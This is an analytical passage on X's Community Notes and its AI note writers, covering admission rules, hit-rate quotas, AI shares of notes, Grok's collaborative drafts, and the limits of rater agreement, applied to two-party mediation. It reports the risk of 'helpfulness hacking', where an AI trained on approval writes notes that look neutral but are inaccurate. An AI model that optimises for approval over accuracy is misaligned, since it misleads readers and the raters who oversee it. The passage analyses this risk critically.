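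X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the system, describes the rules. Outsiders can enter their own AI writers, but each must first write 50 trial notes. At least 95% of these must have working links, at least 98% must pass a filter for abuse, and another model must classify enough of them as addressing the post's claims without giving an opinion. Writers receive lists of posts to work on, based on users' requests for notes and on signals such as people asking X's chatbot whether a post is true. Raters can see that an AI wrote a note, and they rate it under the same rules as any other.

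The number of notes an AI may submit depends on its hit rate, which is its displayed notes minus those judged unhelpful, divided by all its recent notes, excluding those with few ratings and no verdict. If 25 of 100 notes are displayed and five are judged unhelpful, the hit rate is 20%, and the AI may submit the maximum of 500 notes a day. At a hit rate of 10%, it may submit 50.

The share of notes written by AI grew quickly under these rules. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* puts it at 7.4% from September 2025 to March 2026. In June 2026, X's own AI system, Community Writer, produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown. Indicator, which publishes an *AI Community Notes tracker*, has reported that eight AI accounts write half of all notes.

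AI notes also reach the public more often than human ones. R Street found that 18.0% of AI notes did so, compared with 8.9% of human notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) reports 14.1% and 9.0% in later data. The Community Writer's shares for June imply that its notes reached the public at about 1.6 times the rate of all other notes combined.

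These rates don't prove that AI writes better notes, since it can choose posts where a note is likely to succeed. But AI does add coverage, because 42% of the posts with a note on display in June had no proposal from a human, while 30% had none from an AI.

X has tried a closer collaboration with less success. Since February 2026, its chatbot Grok has drafted "collaborative notes", which contributors rate and criticise and Grok then revises, much as the Habermas Machine revises a group statement. De and colleagues found that the drafts improved with revision, but only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached the public. Half of all collaborative notes had five raters or fewer across all versions, and most people who rated a first draft did not rate the second. Drafts also improved less when suggestions came from people with more extreme viewpoints. A mediator that asks for several rounds of criticism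 may likewise run out of willing critics, although parties with money at stake have more reason to return than volunteers do.

### What the raters catch and what they miss

Raters from both sides are well placed to catch slanted wording. If a note calls a politician's mistake a lie, the politician's supporters will probably mark it down, even if the facts are right. Raters can also reward good sourcing, as *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* found. The notes seem accurate too, at least on some subjects. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that judged 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, though it predates the AI writers.

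The method does much less to prevent omission. A true note that embarrasses one side may stay hidden because that side won't approve it, and readers aren't told that a correction exists. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledged early on that the system might work well only on trivial topics, although they had seen good notes on contentious ones. Raters can also approve a false note if both sides share the mistake, since the formula measures only agreement.

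Another weakness is that blocking a note takes less support than getting one displayed. A group promoting a slanted note would need approval from raters with a record of disagreeing with the group, but it may be able to block an accurate note with enough negative ratings from its own side. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to mark down a note refuting a story about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note reached helpful status about three hours after the post and lost it after roughly a day. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused this, but the magazine's researchers found at least 20 similar appeals by that channel and another.

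To limit the influence of bad raters, the 2022 version ignored people whose early ratings matched the eventual verdict less than 66% of the time. This rule and a similar test for authors together removed about half of all raters. But such a rule can also exclude a rater who is right when most others are wrong.

Li and colleagues warned of a different danger, "helpfulness hacking", in which an AI trained to win approval learns to write notes that seem neutral and well sourced but aren't accurate. They also worried that AI notes would become bland and that raters would face more notes than they could check. To help raters, they suggested having one AI attack a note and another defend it.

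The Community Writer now does much of what they described. One of its two writing models was trained on what people found helpful in the past. Each model drafts up to three notes per post, and other models pick the best and reject those unlikely to succeed. One filter checks the sources against screenshots, which should catch some errors, but most of the selection favors notes that people are likely to approve. Miller and colleagues measured approval, speed and views, but did not report a separate check of accuracy. Experts could check an independent sample of displayed AI notes to see whether the notes people approve are also accurate.

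The system also chooses which posts to write notes for. A model trained to predict which posts will get a successful note discards 83% of the system's largest list of posts before any drafting. This saves raters' time but removes about a quarter of the listed posts on which human notes succeeded. Such a model would probably learn to avoid subjects on which the two sides rarely agree. In the terms used for menus of options, the raters have a veto, but the Community Writer has much of the agenda control.

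Community Notes can also delete a note after only three ratings. Its software checks the ratings every minute and removes the note if it predicts with high confidence that the note will fail. This saves other raters from reviewing it, but a few hostile people who rate early might be able to get an accurate note deleted before anyone else sees it.

These choices matter more because X is both referee and main writer. DiResta (2026) points out in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the system, and that its owner often amplifies conspiracy theories about elections. X does publish the scoring code, the ratings and the Community Writer's code, so outsiders can look for bias in what it writes and where. People can also write notes on posts that the AI skips.

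### If there are only two parties

The formula is of little use to two people in a dispute. It needs many ratings to estimate anyone's viewpoint, and the 2022 version ignored raters with fewer than ten ratings and notes with fewer than five. With one rater on each side, requiring support from both sides gives each party a veto.

The parties would also use that veto differently from volunteers. A volunteer who rates a note about a stranger's post loses little by admitting that the note is correct. In the dispute over the unpaid bill, a supplier who approves a damaging inspection report could lose thousands of dollars, and so has a strong reason to call it unhelpful. The remaining evidence would mostly be evidence that neither side minded, which is unlikely to change what either would accept.

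Letting the two sides veto the mediator's wording would be safer than letting them veto evidence. The mediator could show the inspection report even if the supplier objects, and ask both sides only whether its summary of the report is fair. If either side says no, the mediator could quote the report instead. Neither side could then hide the report by objecting, although either could still insist on the longer quotation.

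Outsiders could rate evidence that isn't specific to the dispute. Lawyers who usually act for suppliers and lawyers who usually act for clients might rate statements such as "courts award the full amount in most cases like this". They wouldn't need to see anything confidential. This would take too many ratings for a single dispute, since R Street estimates that X's raters supply 304 ratings for every AI note that succeeds and 908 for every human-written one. It might be reasonable for a statement that a mediator uses in thousands of cases.

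Li and colleagues suggest reusing notes in a similar way, by taking notes that raters have already approved and attaching them to new posts that make the same claim. They warn that a bad match could damage trust. A mediator with a library of approved statements would face the same problem, because a statement about unpaid bills in general may not fit a job the supplier left half finished.
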